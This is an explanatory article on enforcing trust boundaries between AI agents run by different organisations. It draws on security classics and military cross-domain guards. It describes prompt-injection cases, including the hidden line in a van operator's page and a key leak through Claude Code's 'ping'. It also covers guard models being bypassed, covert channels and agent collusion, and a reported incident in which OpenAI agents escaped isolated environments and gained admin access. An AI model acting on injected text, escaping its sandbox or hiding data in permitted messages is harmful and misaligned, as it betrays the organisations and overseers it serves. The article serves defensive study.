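# Trust boundaries between AI agents in different security domains

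## What a trust boundary between agents is and what enforcing one requires

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data, a request or authority passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. A web shop has one where a stranger's order form reaches its database. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on someone's behalf. They create more of these boundaries because one organisation's agent increasingly sends requests to agents that other organisations run. Each organisation has rules on who may do what and who may learn what, but those rules are hard to enforce once the work has left the organisation that wrote them.

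*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act at its own discretion. A tool might search a database, send an email or make a payment. The model only produces text, some of which proposes a tool call, and the scaffolding executes the call. Ordinary software can therefore intercept a proposed call before it runs.

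### Security domains and the two directions of trust

CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, defines a security domain as a domain that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority. NIST's glossary entry for *security domain* lists this definition beside looser ones, including an ISO definition that requires only a common policy. For agents, the single authority matters more than the policy. Two hospitals with identical privacy policies can still be separate domains, because neither can change the other's permissions, read its logs or switch off its agents.

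A trust boundary can also separate agents within one company. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in a risk framework for the financial industry, describes a compromised fraud-detection agent that issues false clearances to a payment agent. The payment agent works as designed and sends the fraudulent payments. More broadly, FINOS worries that an attacker who takes over a low-risk agent can reach a high-risk one through the messages and databases they share.

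Trust across a boundary covers both what the other party may learn and what it may influence. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) separates unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification of it, and lists denial of use as a third kind of violation. Security engineers usually call protection against the first two secrecy and integrity. A party's trust level must specify both, and they often differ. An outside auditor may read all of a firm's accounts but change none of them, while people plan their day by a public railway timetable without telling the railway anything about themselves.

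Each direction also has its own kind of authorised exception. Declassification permits the release of specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes both.

### A request that crosses three boundaries

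Suppose a patient is leaving hospital on Friday after a hip operation and needs a wheelchair-accessible ride home, which their insurer covers. The hospital's records agent can read charts and write discharge notes. The insurer's claims agent can read policies and commit money. A transport-booking agent on the public web takes requests from anyone and finds vehicles by reading van operators' web pages.

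A nurse tells the records agent to arrange the ride. The records agent sends the claims agent the patient's name, membership number, operation and discharge time. The claims agent confirms that the policy covers the ride, then asks the booking agent for a vehicle with a wheelchair ramp, giving two addresses and a time. The booking agent searches the operators' pages and finds a van for $95. It sends the offer back to the claims agent, the insurer accepts the price, and the records agent receives the pick-up time and enters it in the discharge note.

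| Boundary | What may go out | What may come back, and with what weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and insurer | Name, membership number, operation, discharge time; nothing else from the chart | A coverage decision, final as to cost; no authority over the chart |
| Insurer and booking agent | Two addresses, a time, the wheelchair requirement; neither the operation nor the policy | A vehicle, a price and a time, as an offer the insurer can refuse |
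| Booking agent and operators' pages | A search for suitable vans in the area | Advertised facts; no instructions |

The hospital trusts the claims agent with confidential information but gives it little influence over medical records. The booking agent should learn very little about the patient, but it has more influence over what staff do, because they will wheel the patient to the front door if it reports that a van is coming at three. The hospital has a contract with the insurer but not with the booking service, and it knows nothing about the van operator, even though a line in the discharge note comes from the operator's web page.

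### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. The party is called a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability.

The two steps are easy to confuse, especially between machines. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, warned that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other computer was highly secure. A malicious user who controlled one node might then compromise the whole network. The same problem arises between agents. A valid signature shows that a message came from the insurer's agent, but not whether the request is proper or where the claims agent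 got the idea for it.

A program can also do harm using authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in the system directory where it was stored, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

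Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a particular write. More checks inside the compiler were unlikely to solve the problem. Refusing to write to any file in the system directory would have blocked customers with legitimate access to it, and refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but then found that some applications needed more than two.

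Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer with no right to the billing file could not have handed over a capability for it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal characterisation of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the "influence" side of trust.

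The hospital's records agent is a deputy of this kind. It has the hospital's authority to read charts, and it acts on requests from the insurer. Suppose the claims agent asks for the full discharge summary, saying that "the vehicle operator requires it". The request passes authentication, and the records agent is allowed to read the summary and to send documents to the insurer. Unless some component separately checks whether the insurer is authorised to have this document for this purpose, the summary leaves the hospital.

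### Prompt injection, and why the model cannot be the guard

Such a request could start with the van operator, through prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model treats as instructions even though its author has no right to give them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The van operator could similarly hide a line telling any assistant to obtain the passenger's discharge summary before confirming. The booking agent repeats this as a condition of the booking, the claims agent forwards it, and the records agent receives it from an insurer with valid credentials.

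The problem resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Database engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the field as a command, but language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instruction and data. The hospital's rule about discharge summaries and the van operator's hidden line are part of the same context, and the model uses both to make its prediction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's compiler, which engineers could at least give a command for choosing between its authorities.

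Forbidding agents from following any instructions they find would not work either. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that tool documentation is also outside text that changes what an agent does, and the agent cannot use the tool without it. They distinguish an attack from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A model cannot reliably determine where text came from using the text alone.

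Models have become much harder to fool. VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt; safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. Later in the year, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend, but the progress is real and valuable to anyone deploying a model.

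It still falls short of what a guard needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a checker correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would almost certainly have broken Opus 4.6. About a fifth of cases held out through 200, so some situations evidently resist repeated attempts. But attackers also learn from failure and adjust their wording, which the formula does not account for.

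A second model that guards the first is open to the same kind of attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers optimised inputs against the model and the guard separately and got past both together. The paper also notes that nobody has a formal specification of what such a guard should allow, so nobody can prove that it allows only that, however well it scores. The paper proposes leaving planning and interpretation to the model, treating the model as untrusted, and having separate deterministic software authorise each action.

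David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Once the records agent has read the van operator's words, it should have no more access to charts than the van operator has. The rule is demanding but clear within one organisation. It is harder to apply across domains because the van operator's words arrived under the insurer's name.

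### The tests of an enforcement mechanism

The requirements for software that can do this job date from Anderson's 1972 report. Anderson and a panel of specialists were considering computers shared by users with different clearances, any of whom might be hostile. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised kinds of access. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three conditions:

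1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson showed how the HIS 635, a commercial system of the day running the GCOS III operating system, failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. The supervisor was not an adequate monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several times.

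Saltzer and Schroeder generalised the second condition into the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. They drew two consequences that matter between organisations. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering earlier decisions, since authority may have changed. For example, a hospital that approved the insurer's agent at nine in the morning and reuses that decision in the afternoon may be relying on a contract that ended at noon.

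The same paper recommends keeping the mechanism small because normal use does not exercise improper access paths, so a mistake that opens one can go unnoticed indefinitely. It also recommends refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake then tends to cause a refusal that somebody complains about.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve even for an organisation that controls all the systems involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's own agents escaped their isolated environments during internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards disabled. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but they could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outbound requests on their behalf. The service also had storage that several runs could write to, so supposedly separate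 agents could communicate. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. In the hospital, a shared calendar could create a similar gap. If the records agent cannot email a chart to the insurer but can paste it into an appointment that the insurer's staff can open, the chart can cross the boundary without being checked.

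Anderson said explicitly that the reference monitor depends on reliable user authentication, physical security, and protected communications. One authority running one computer centre could provide all three, but the hospital cannot provide them for the insurer. The hospital's monitor can verify that a request carries the claims agent's credential. However, the agent runs in the insurer's domain, so the hospital learns that someone has taken it over only if the insurer notices and reports it.

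### Stated, monitored and enforced rules

The hospital can state, monitor or enforce the rule that the insurer never receives psychiatric notes. It can state the rule in the records agent's prompt or in its contract with the insurer. It can monitor for violations by having software or staff inspect the traffic and raise an alarm. It can enforce the rule by giving the tool that sends documents to the insurer no access to psychiatric notes, so that any call to send them fails whatever the model proposes.

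*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack against a system of six cooperating agents. With guardrails stated in the system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, 67% of the agents remained vulnerable to at least one violation of their permitted scope. Monitoring communication between agents for anomalies caught 84% of the attacks routed through the coordinating agent. Restricting each agent to the tools its role required eliminated privilege escalation, in which an agent gains powers beyond its role. Monitoring and tool restriction, combined with signed messages and the cleaning of inputs and outputs, reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%.

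This is one small system under attacks that its tester selected, and I would not carry the percentages over to a hospital.

The finding on tools does carry over because it follows from the design. An agent cannot use a tool it does not have, however a request is worded. Restricting tools does not, however, prevent an agent from misusing the ones it is allowed to have.

Monitoring is still useful because some rules can't be stated exactly. For example, "send the insurer only what it needs" requires a judgement about need that no fixed list of document types can capture. Monitoring after the event works better when an agent acts on another's request than when it shares information. The insurer can cancel a van it should not have booked, but the hospital cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the insurer.

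### Four questions about any boundary

Schemes for enforcing trust boundaries use very different machinery, from military network hardware to signed tokens. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Who writes the rule? The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent's task arrives in a sentence from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues take the instruction to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy allows the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else, and it changes as soon as the user asks for a summary instead. Between domains, two authorities have a claim to write the rule for one exchange.

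2. What checks it? The candidates are a model, a person and a deterministic program, and for each of them it matters whether every route passes the check. People are a weaker check than they look, since a user may approve a prompt without understanding it.

3. What evidence from the other domain does the check rely on? It may be a signature, a token that carries delegated authority, a label on the data, or just the other agent's own statement. Each leaves the hospital depending on something the insurer did properly and the hospital did not see.

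4. What still gets through? Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands but let `ping`, which tests a network connection, run without it. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the address that `ping` looked up. Leaks also occur with every check working and every field permitted. A request for a wheelchair van from the orthopaedic entrance, on a Friday afternoon, to a home address, tells the booking service a fair amount about why the passenger was in hospital.

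## Guards between classified networks

Armed forces and intelligence agencies enforced trust boundaries between computers decades before language models could use tools. They keep unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks and move information between them through cross-domain solutions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a cross-domain solution as an assured system that controls the flow of data between security domains. Such a system blocks everything by default and passes only data that predefined rules identify as good. The guard is the component that inspects and releases messages. It checks the content that network services exchange, while a firewall mainly limits which services may connect.

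### The rules on reading and writing

With paper documents the rule was simple: an official cleared to Secret could read Secret files and anything below. Computers made it inadequate, because a program run by a cleared official can copy whatever it reads. The US military worried about Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while collecting files for whoever wrote them. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical treatment of the problem, and the model that carries their names has two rules:

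- No reading up. A program running at Secret cannot open a Top Secret file.
- No writing down. The same program cannot save anything to an unclassified folder, even the lunch menu.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, states the rules formally. Let sl(*x*) be the security level of *x*. A program *s* may read a file *a* only if sl(*a*) ≤ sl(*s*), and may modify a file *b* only if sl(*s*) ≤ sl(*b*). If it does both, then sl(*a*) ≤ sl(*b*), so it can't carry information from *a* to a lower level. The same holds for a chain of programs, whether or not the programs are honest. The rules therefore confine a language model just as tightly after a successful prompt injection.

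Biba reversed both rules to protect integrity. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may modify only data that is no more trustworthy than itself. For example, a heart monitor's calibration program cannot take its settings from a file that anyone on the ward can edit. Biba also covered invocation, where one program calls another to perform an action. Of the three operations, invocation is the closest to a request between agents.

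| Operation | Secrecy (Bell–LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Data at or below the program's level | Data at or above the program's level |
| Modify | Data at or above its level | Data at or below its level |
| Invoke | Programs at or above its level | Programs at or below its level |

Applied together, the rules can block all communication between two agents. If one agent holds secrets and does important work, and an outside agent has neither clearance nor much trust, the first cannot call the second because the call might leak a secret, and the second cannot call the first because the call might corrupt the first agent's work. Any communication between them needs an authorised exception, and a guard is a machine that applies such exceptions.

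Biba considered a more lenient version, the low-water mark policy. A program may read untrustworthy data, but its integrity level then falls to that of the data. This is nearly the rule that David C relayed for language models, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied its input. Biba found that the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could lose the right to modify files it needed by reading untrustworthy data, and only a restart would restore that right. Labels on language-model agents have the same problem.

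From about 1980 to 2005, the US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into computers that could hold information at several classification levels at once. These computers proved expensive to build and awkward to run, and ordinary hardware became cheap. Most government systems now run at a single level, with guards between the networks. Some transfers had no guard. According to DISA (2025), the agency that runs much of the US military's IT, moving software from unclassified to classified systems often meant burning CDs by hand until the agency approved a cross-domain solution for the job.

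### A message through a guard

Suppose a headquarters on a Secret network has to tell a port authority on an unclassified network where a supply ship is. The headquarters' software produces a report with five fields: the ship's name, latitude, longitude, time and a classification label.

1. The guard ends the headquarters' connection. It has a separate network interface on each side, and no packet travels straight from one to the other.
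2. It removes the protocol, meaning the addresses, headers and session options that carried the report, and keeps only the report. An attacker could hide data or an exploit in any of these.
3. It checks format and content. There must be exactly five fields, the latitude must lie between −90 and 90, and the name must be on a list of ships whose positions the port may have. The guard refuses a report with a sixth field, whatever the field contains.
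4. It compares the label with what the port is cleared to receive, and verifies a digital signature showing that an authorised party applied the label.
5. If the policy requires human review, the report waits until a reviewer has read and approved it.
6. The guard either writes a fresh copy and sends it over its own connection to the port, or refuses it. It logs the decision in both cases.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) describes a guard called X-ARBITOR that works with structured messages of this kind. Administrators can add a filter for a new format by supplying a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields, without changing the guard's code. X-ARBITOR also carries PDF and Microsoft Office files and supports human review. Office files are much harder to check than five fields, since they can contain macros, images and remnants of earlier drafts. The filters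 therefore have to check that data complies with release policy and also reduce the risk of attack from embedded content, according to AFRL's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*.

The rule against writing down bars a program on a Secret network from producing an unclassified report. These reports can be labelled unclassified because someone with the authority to declassify decided beforehand that the port may know the positions of certain ships. The guard only applies that decision to each report.

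Where data needs to move only one way, an agency can use a data diode, a device that physically cannot carry a signal backwards. Data usually goes up, from the less secret network to the more secret one, and the sender never learns whether it arrived. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump allows acknowledgements back down, but buffers them and randomises their timing so that a program on the secret side can signal very little by answering early or late. A diode enforces Bell–LaPadula's direction of flow but not Biba's, so it can carry up an email containing hidden instructions for a language model. If the secret network has another way out, a model following those instructions could try to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists, among the basic threats to any such connection, malicious software that goes up in order to send data back down.

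### Building and approving a guard

If the code that handles a guard's network connections can write directly to the outgoing side, a flaw in that code can let data bypass the guard's filters. An architecture called MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) addresses this by dividing a machine into compartments. Information may pass between compartments of different security domains only through a trustworthy monitor. The separation mechanism and its monitors must be non-bypassable, evaluatable (simple enough for an assessor to examine), always invoked and tamper-proof.

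These are close to Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor, except that the second is split into two: no route may avoid the monitor, and the monitor must check every message. The split is useful because a system can meet one half and fail the other. If a guard checks only the first message of each session, most of the traffic goes unchecked even when no route avoids the guard.

Assessors then test the product. In the United States, an office within the National Security Agency oversees the evaluation of cross-domain solutions, and a product must be on an approved list before a military site can install it. Approval covers a particular use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a decision to accept the risk of one cross-domain solution does not automatically apply to another, and that new uses can make a previously safe installation less secure. The guard must also be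 protected as strictly as the more sensitive network, because a gateway takes on the highest classification of the domains it connects (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

Two approved systems can be unsafe when connected. Under American rules of the 1980s, a system with the second-highest security grade could handle Unclassified to Secret, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. Connecting one system of each kind at the Secret level creates a path between Top Secret and Unclassified. Engineers call this the cascade problem. Chains of agents are prone to it, because each pair of organisations can approve its own link without anyone assessing the whole path.

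NATO's members run their own networks, which adds a further complication. NATO's Information Exchange Gateway is a standard design for connecting NATO, member states, coalition partners and outside organisations. It has five main scenarios, each with variants, which take account of the classifications on both sides and who owns, administers and sets policy for each domain. The gateway provides three groups of services. One exchanges information and translates formats, another ensures that only intended information crosses, and the third protects the gateway itself. Some scenarios require a guard and others do not, so the ownership of the two networks affects whether a guard is needed.

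### A position report and a paraphrase

Some of a guard's effectiveness comes from conditions outside it. Within one government, a single authority defines the labels, so "Secret" means the same thing on both networks. Even close allies have to translate some labels. Britain, for example, treats "NATO Secret" as less secret than its own "Secret". Many military links also carry only a few types of message, in fixed formats that rarely change. The hospital and the insurer from the earlier example have no shared authority over labels, and their agents write to each other in ordinary sentences rather than fixed formats.

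Suppose the headquarters has an AI agent that can read its Secret files. One file records that the fleet's only refuelling ship has defective pumps and will be in dock until the end of April. A partner's scheduling agent, on an unclassified network, asks whether a joint exercise could take place in March. The headquarters' agent replies, "May would suit us better, as refuelling at sea will be easier to arrange."

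The reply contains no ship's name, classified phrase or date from the file. A guard can confirm that it is valid text of permitted length with no forbidden words. But a partner who knows that the fleet has only one refuelling ship can infer from the reply that the ship is out of action. To catch this, the guard would need information about the file's contents, which of its facts are secret and what the partner already knows, and would then have to work out what the reply reveals. No schema can express that check. A second language model could attempt it and might often be right, but assessors could not analyse the model in the way MILS requires.

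The guard can't rely on the agent to mark its own reply "unclassified" either, because the agent's output is what the guard is supposed to check. Since the agent has read a Secret file, everything it now writes counts as Secret under the rule against writing down, so the guard refuses both the reply about May and "Tuesday is fine".

A compromise is to make the agent choose from a menu, say March, April, May or none of these. The guard can check that the answer is on the menu, and one choice from four carries at most two bits, too few to leak a file. The answer can still reveal that March is impossible. A person with authority over the secret should decide whether the partner may know that, and can decide once for the whole menu. Fixed formats make such decisions manageable because they allow few possible messages.

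### Language models behind the guards

Defence ministries want AI to work with cross-domain transfer. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, reports that the US Air Force's AI strategy prioritises automated multi-level security so that personnel keep access to critical information. Intelligence Community News' *Everfox launches new high-speed guard* covers a product launched in August 2026 and links it to the US defence department's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for faster access to data across domains. A vendor's product launch is better evidence of demand than of what a guard can safely do with a model's output.

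Nextgov's commentary *Bridging the gap* (2025) gives more specific uses for cross-domain solutions, which could bring untrusted data to models for training, share classified AI capabilities with partners, and connect people on one network to an AI tool on another. It mentions connecting users in an unclassified environment to a powerful AI tool available only on a highly classified network. This is the hard case, because their questions would go up and free-text answers would come down. An agency could make it easier by starting a fresh copy of the model for each unclassified question, with no access to classified files. The model would then have no secrets to paraphrase, provided it was not trained on classified data.

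Official rules are more cautious. A notice of 30 March from the Information Security Oversight Office at the US National Archives (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from putting classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments not accredited for such information. Agencies may consider other systems case by case, with their security and classification staff involved. The notice does not mention guards or agents. Read literally, the ban on connections to unaccredited environments could cover a model on a Secret network that is connected to an unclassified network through an approved guard. An agency that wants to build such a system would need to have this clarified.

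ISOO also describes an "asymmetric" AI system, which takes in outside information such as public web pages but keeps what the user types within the session or a boundary set by the administrator. It works like a data diode and has the same weakness. It protects secrets, but web pages can carry injected instructions that manipulate the model's advice to its users. Outbound traffic is also hard to block for an agent that searches, because each query sends free text to a public network. Some "browse-down" systems let human users click links on a less secret network but not type, though even their choice of links reveals some information.

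Britain's NCSC now treats cross domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, and "not just a single appliance" meant to eliminate risk (*Cross domain approach and architecture*, 2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones, and says it also covers video calls and software services in other environments. The NCSC also counts AI that discovers weaknesses among the threats. This matters for the guards themselves, because their filters have to interpret complicated files from hostile senders.

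### Covert channels, over-classification and the reviewer's queue

A covert channel sends information through something that was not designed for communication. On a shared computer, a Top Secret program can raise and lower the processor's clock speed to send a file in ones and zeros, at several tens of bits per second, while an unclassified program watches. Separate networks remove the shared processor, but the timing of permitted messages can still carry information. If the headquarters' software sends position reports on even seconds for a one and odd seconds for a zero, each report carries an extra bit past every content filter.

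The fields can carry more hidden data. Latitude and longitude to the nearest minute of arc allow 10,800 × 21,600 combinations, or about 28 bits, so a malicious program could send a 256-bit encryption key in ten reports by falsifying the positions. If the guard rounds positions to whole degrees, each report carries just under 16 bits and the key takes seventeen reports. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes more generally that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in valid data, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex data types can reduce the bandwidth of such channels but is unlikely to eliminate the risk.

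The tolerable bandwidth depends on the size of the secret. The US Department of Defense has used a target of one bit per second. At that rate, a ten-megabyte satellite photograph takes about two and a half years to leak. Much of what an agent learns from its files would fit in a sentence, and a 60-character sentence leaks in eight minutes.

Over-classification happens when the rules work as designed, because a program that has read a Secret file marks everything it writes as Secret. Other programs read that output and do the same, until harmless material is classified too highly for most people to use. Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system with separate databases for ordinary supplies, such as jet fuel, and special ones, such as nuclear bombs, connected by a pump. After the Cold War, classification rules eased and almost all the remaining Secret information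 turned out to be static, such as operating manuals, so the Air Force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

A message usually goes to a human reviewer when its label is too high or its content is too complicated for the filters. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each message clears 240 in an eight-hour day, and a handful of busy agents could produce that many in a morning. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but each would still have to notice that a polite sentence about May reveals information about the refuelling ship. Long delays also lead people to use unguarded routes. During the coronavirus pandemic, British ministers held cabinet meetings on Zoom because the government's encrypted video terminals were classified and ministers could not take them home.

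## The 2025 research agenda for agents of different owners

Companies whose agents work together usually lack the shared labels and fixed message formats that military guards depend on. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* describes what could go wrong between such agents and how researchers might respond. Ko, Jeong and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and have since revised it.

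The agenda's default attacker is a single malicious or corrupted agent that sees only the messages that the policy between the organisations allows it to see. It does not intercept other messages or break encryption. Several corrupted agents working together would make some attacks easier, especially collusion.

### Seven ways for a partnership to go wrong

| Challenge | Example from Ko and colleagues |
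|---|---|
| Agents form teams that nobody has vetted | A useful open-source model with a hidden backdoor joins a team and leaks its data |
| Agents of different owners collude | A purchasing agent writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45, which tells another firm's inventory agent to overstate the stock it needs |
| Owners have conflicting goals and no common authority | A drug company's agent poses as a medical director and steers a hospital towards expensive drugs |
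| Agents learn from each other's updates and drift | Mislabelled training data in one content-moderation system teach a second system to miss disguised advertisements |
| Nobody can trace where information came from | An altered revenue forecast leads another firm's agent into a bad trade, and neither firm's log holds the whole story |
| Each agent sees only part of a conversation | Two permitted answers together disclose someone's salary |
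| Encryption hides data from the agents that process it | A patient decrypts a prescription and changes the dose, and the pharmacy cannot tell |

Most of these are hypothetical scenarios, although attackers have planted backdoored models on Hugging Face. According to Ko and colleagues, earlier work partly covers two of the seven challenges, collusion and encryption, and does not address the other five.

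Military methods would deal with some of the examples. A guard that writes a fresh copy of each order, with every price to two decimal places, would erase the purchasing agent's signal. The agents could still hide signals in many other places, such as PDF invoices, program code and multilingual text.

### The payroll example

The salary leak is the hardest of the seven for a guard, because neither message contains anything hidden. Suppose a company runs its own HR agent and an outside firm runs its payroll agent. Company policy lets both agents give outsiders summary statistics but forbids them to reveal an individual's salary. A contractor asks the payroll agent for the highest salary in the twelve-member AI research department and gets $412,000. The contractor then asks the HR agent who the department's highest-paid member is, and it names Ruth Hallam.

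The payroll agent's answer could apply to any of twelve people, and the HR agent's answer contains no figure, but together they disclose Hallam's pay. Hiding the salary table from the contractor does not prevent this, because the contractor never opens it.

The company could ban questions about maximums, because a maximum is always one person's salary, but the contractor can still ask for totals. If all twelve members together earn $2,772,000, and the eleven other than Hallam, the director, earn $2,360,000, then Hallam earns $412,000.

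Database researchers were working on this kind of subtraction in the 1970s. *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, distinguishes inference controls, which prevent a questioner from deducing secrets by combining answers, from access controls on who may read data and flow controls on where data may go. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that the obvious inference control, refusing questions about very small groups, fails.

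In one example, a college database of twelve people answers only questions that cover between two and ten of them. The upper limit is there because subtracting a large group's total from the overall total would reveal a small group's. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors. A questioner instead asks for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

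This attack, which builds on work by Jan Schlörer, requires some knowledge of Dodd and a new pair of questions for each target. Denning and colleagues found a general version that works on anyone. Let *n* be the number of people in the database, *k* the smallest group it will answer about, and *q* the total salary of a group. The questioner picks any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, such as the men. For a forbidden small group *C*,

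*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone)

Together, the two sums count everyone outside *C* once, because each person is either in *T* or not, and count the members of *C* twice. Subtracting the total for everyone therefore leaves the total for *C*. The database will not answer a query about everyone, but the totals for men and for women add up to that total. For Dodd, the calculation is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which again gives $15,000.

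Almost every database contains a suitable *T*, and varied records make one more likely. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't maintain complete secrecy while giving exact statistics about arbitrary groups, so designers have to relax one or the other.

### Keeping a history of answers

Checking each question separately cannot solve the problem, because no single question is objectionable. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) observed that even sophisticated access controls had "no notion of a history of information already given out". *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) describes a program called the audit expert that keeps such a history. It stores each answered question about a total as a row with one column per person, containing a 1 if the question covers that person and a 0 if not.

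In the payroll example, the department total is a row of twelve 1s. The total without the director, Hallam, is the same row with a 0 in her column. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a 1 only in Hallam's column, so the program can detect that the new answer would disclose her salary, and the database can withhold it. Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, which may be practical for a small database.

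This is full enforcement, because a fixed program decides before the answer goes out, but its history must include every question, whoever asked it. If the contractor puts one question to the payroll firm's agent and the other to the company's, neither agent's history contains both rows. Keeping a separate history for each contractor would not work either, because two contractors could ask one question each. The question "who is the highest-paid?" also has no row, because it does not ask for a total.

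The company and the payroll firm could instead agree on a fixed list of statistics, much as the headquarters offered its partner a menu of months. Census agencies similarly decide in advance which cells of a table to publish. The payroll agent could also round salaries to the nearest $50,000, so that the contractor learns only that Hallam earns between $375,000 and $425,000. Neither remedy needs a shared history, but both give up part of an agent's appeal, which is that a partner can ask it anything and get a precise answer.

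Language models can sometimes detect when harmless pieces of data would reveal something sensitive in combination. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios where each agent held a harmless table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. An attacking model started with a correct plan for combining the tables. Agents that reasoned only from their own data blocked 31% of the sensitive inferences when they ran on Qwen3-32B, 34% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% on GPT-5. When the agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked between 86% and 90%. About a third of harmless requests also failed, roughly as many as without pooling.

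Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better from their own data alone. Pooling, however, requires each owner to show the others what its partners have been asking. Ko and colleagues point out that contracts or regulation may forbid organisations from sharing such logs.

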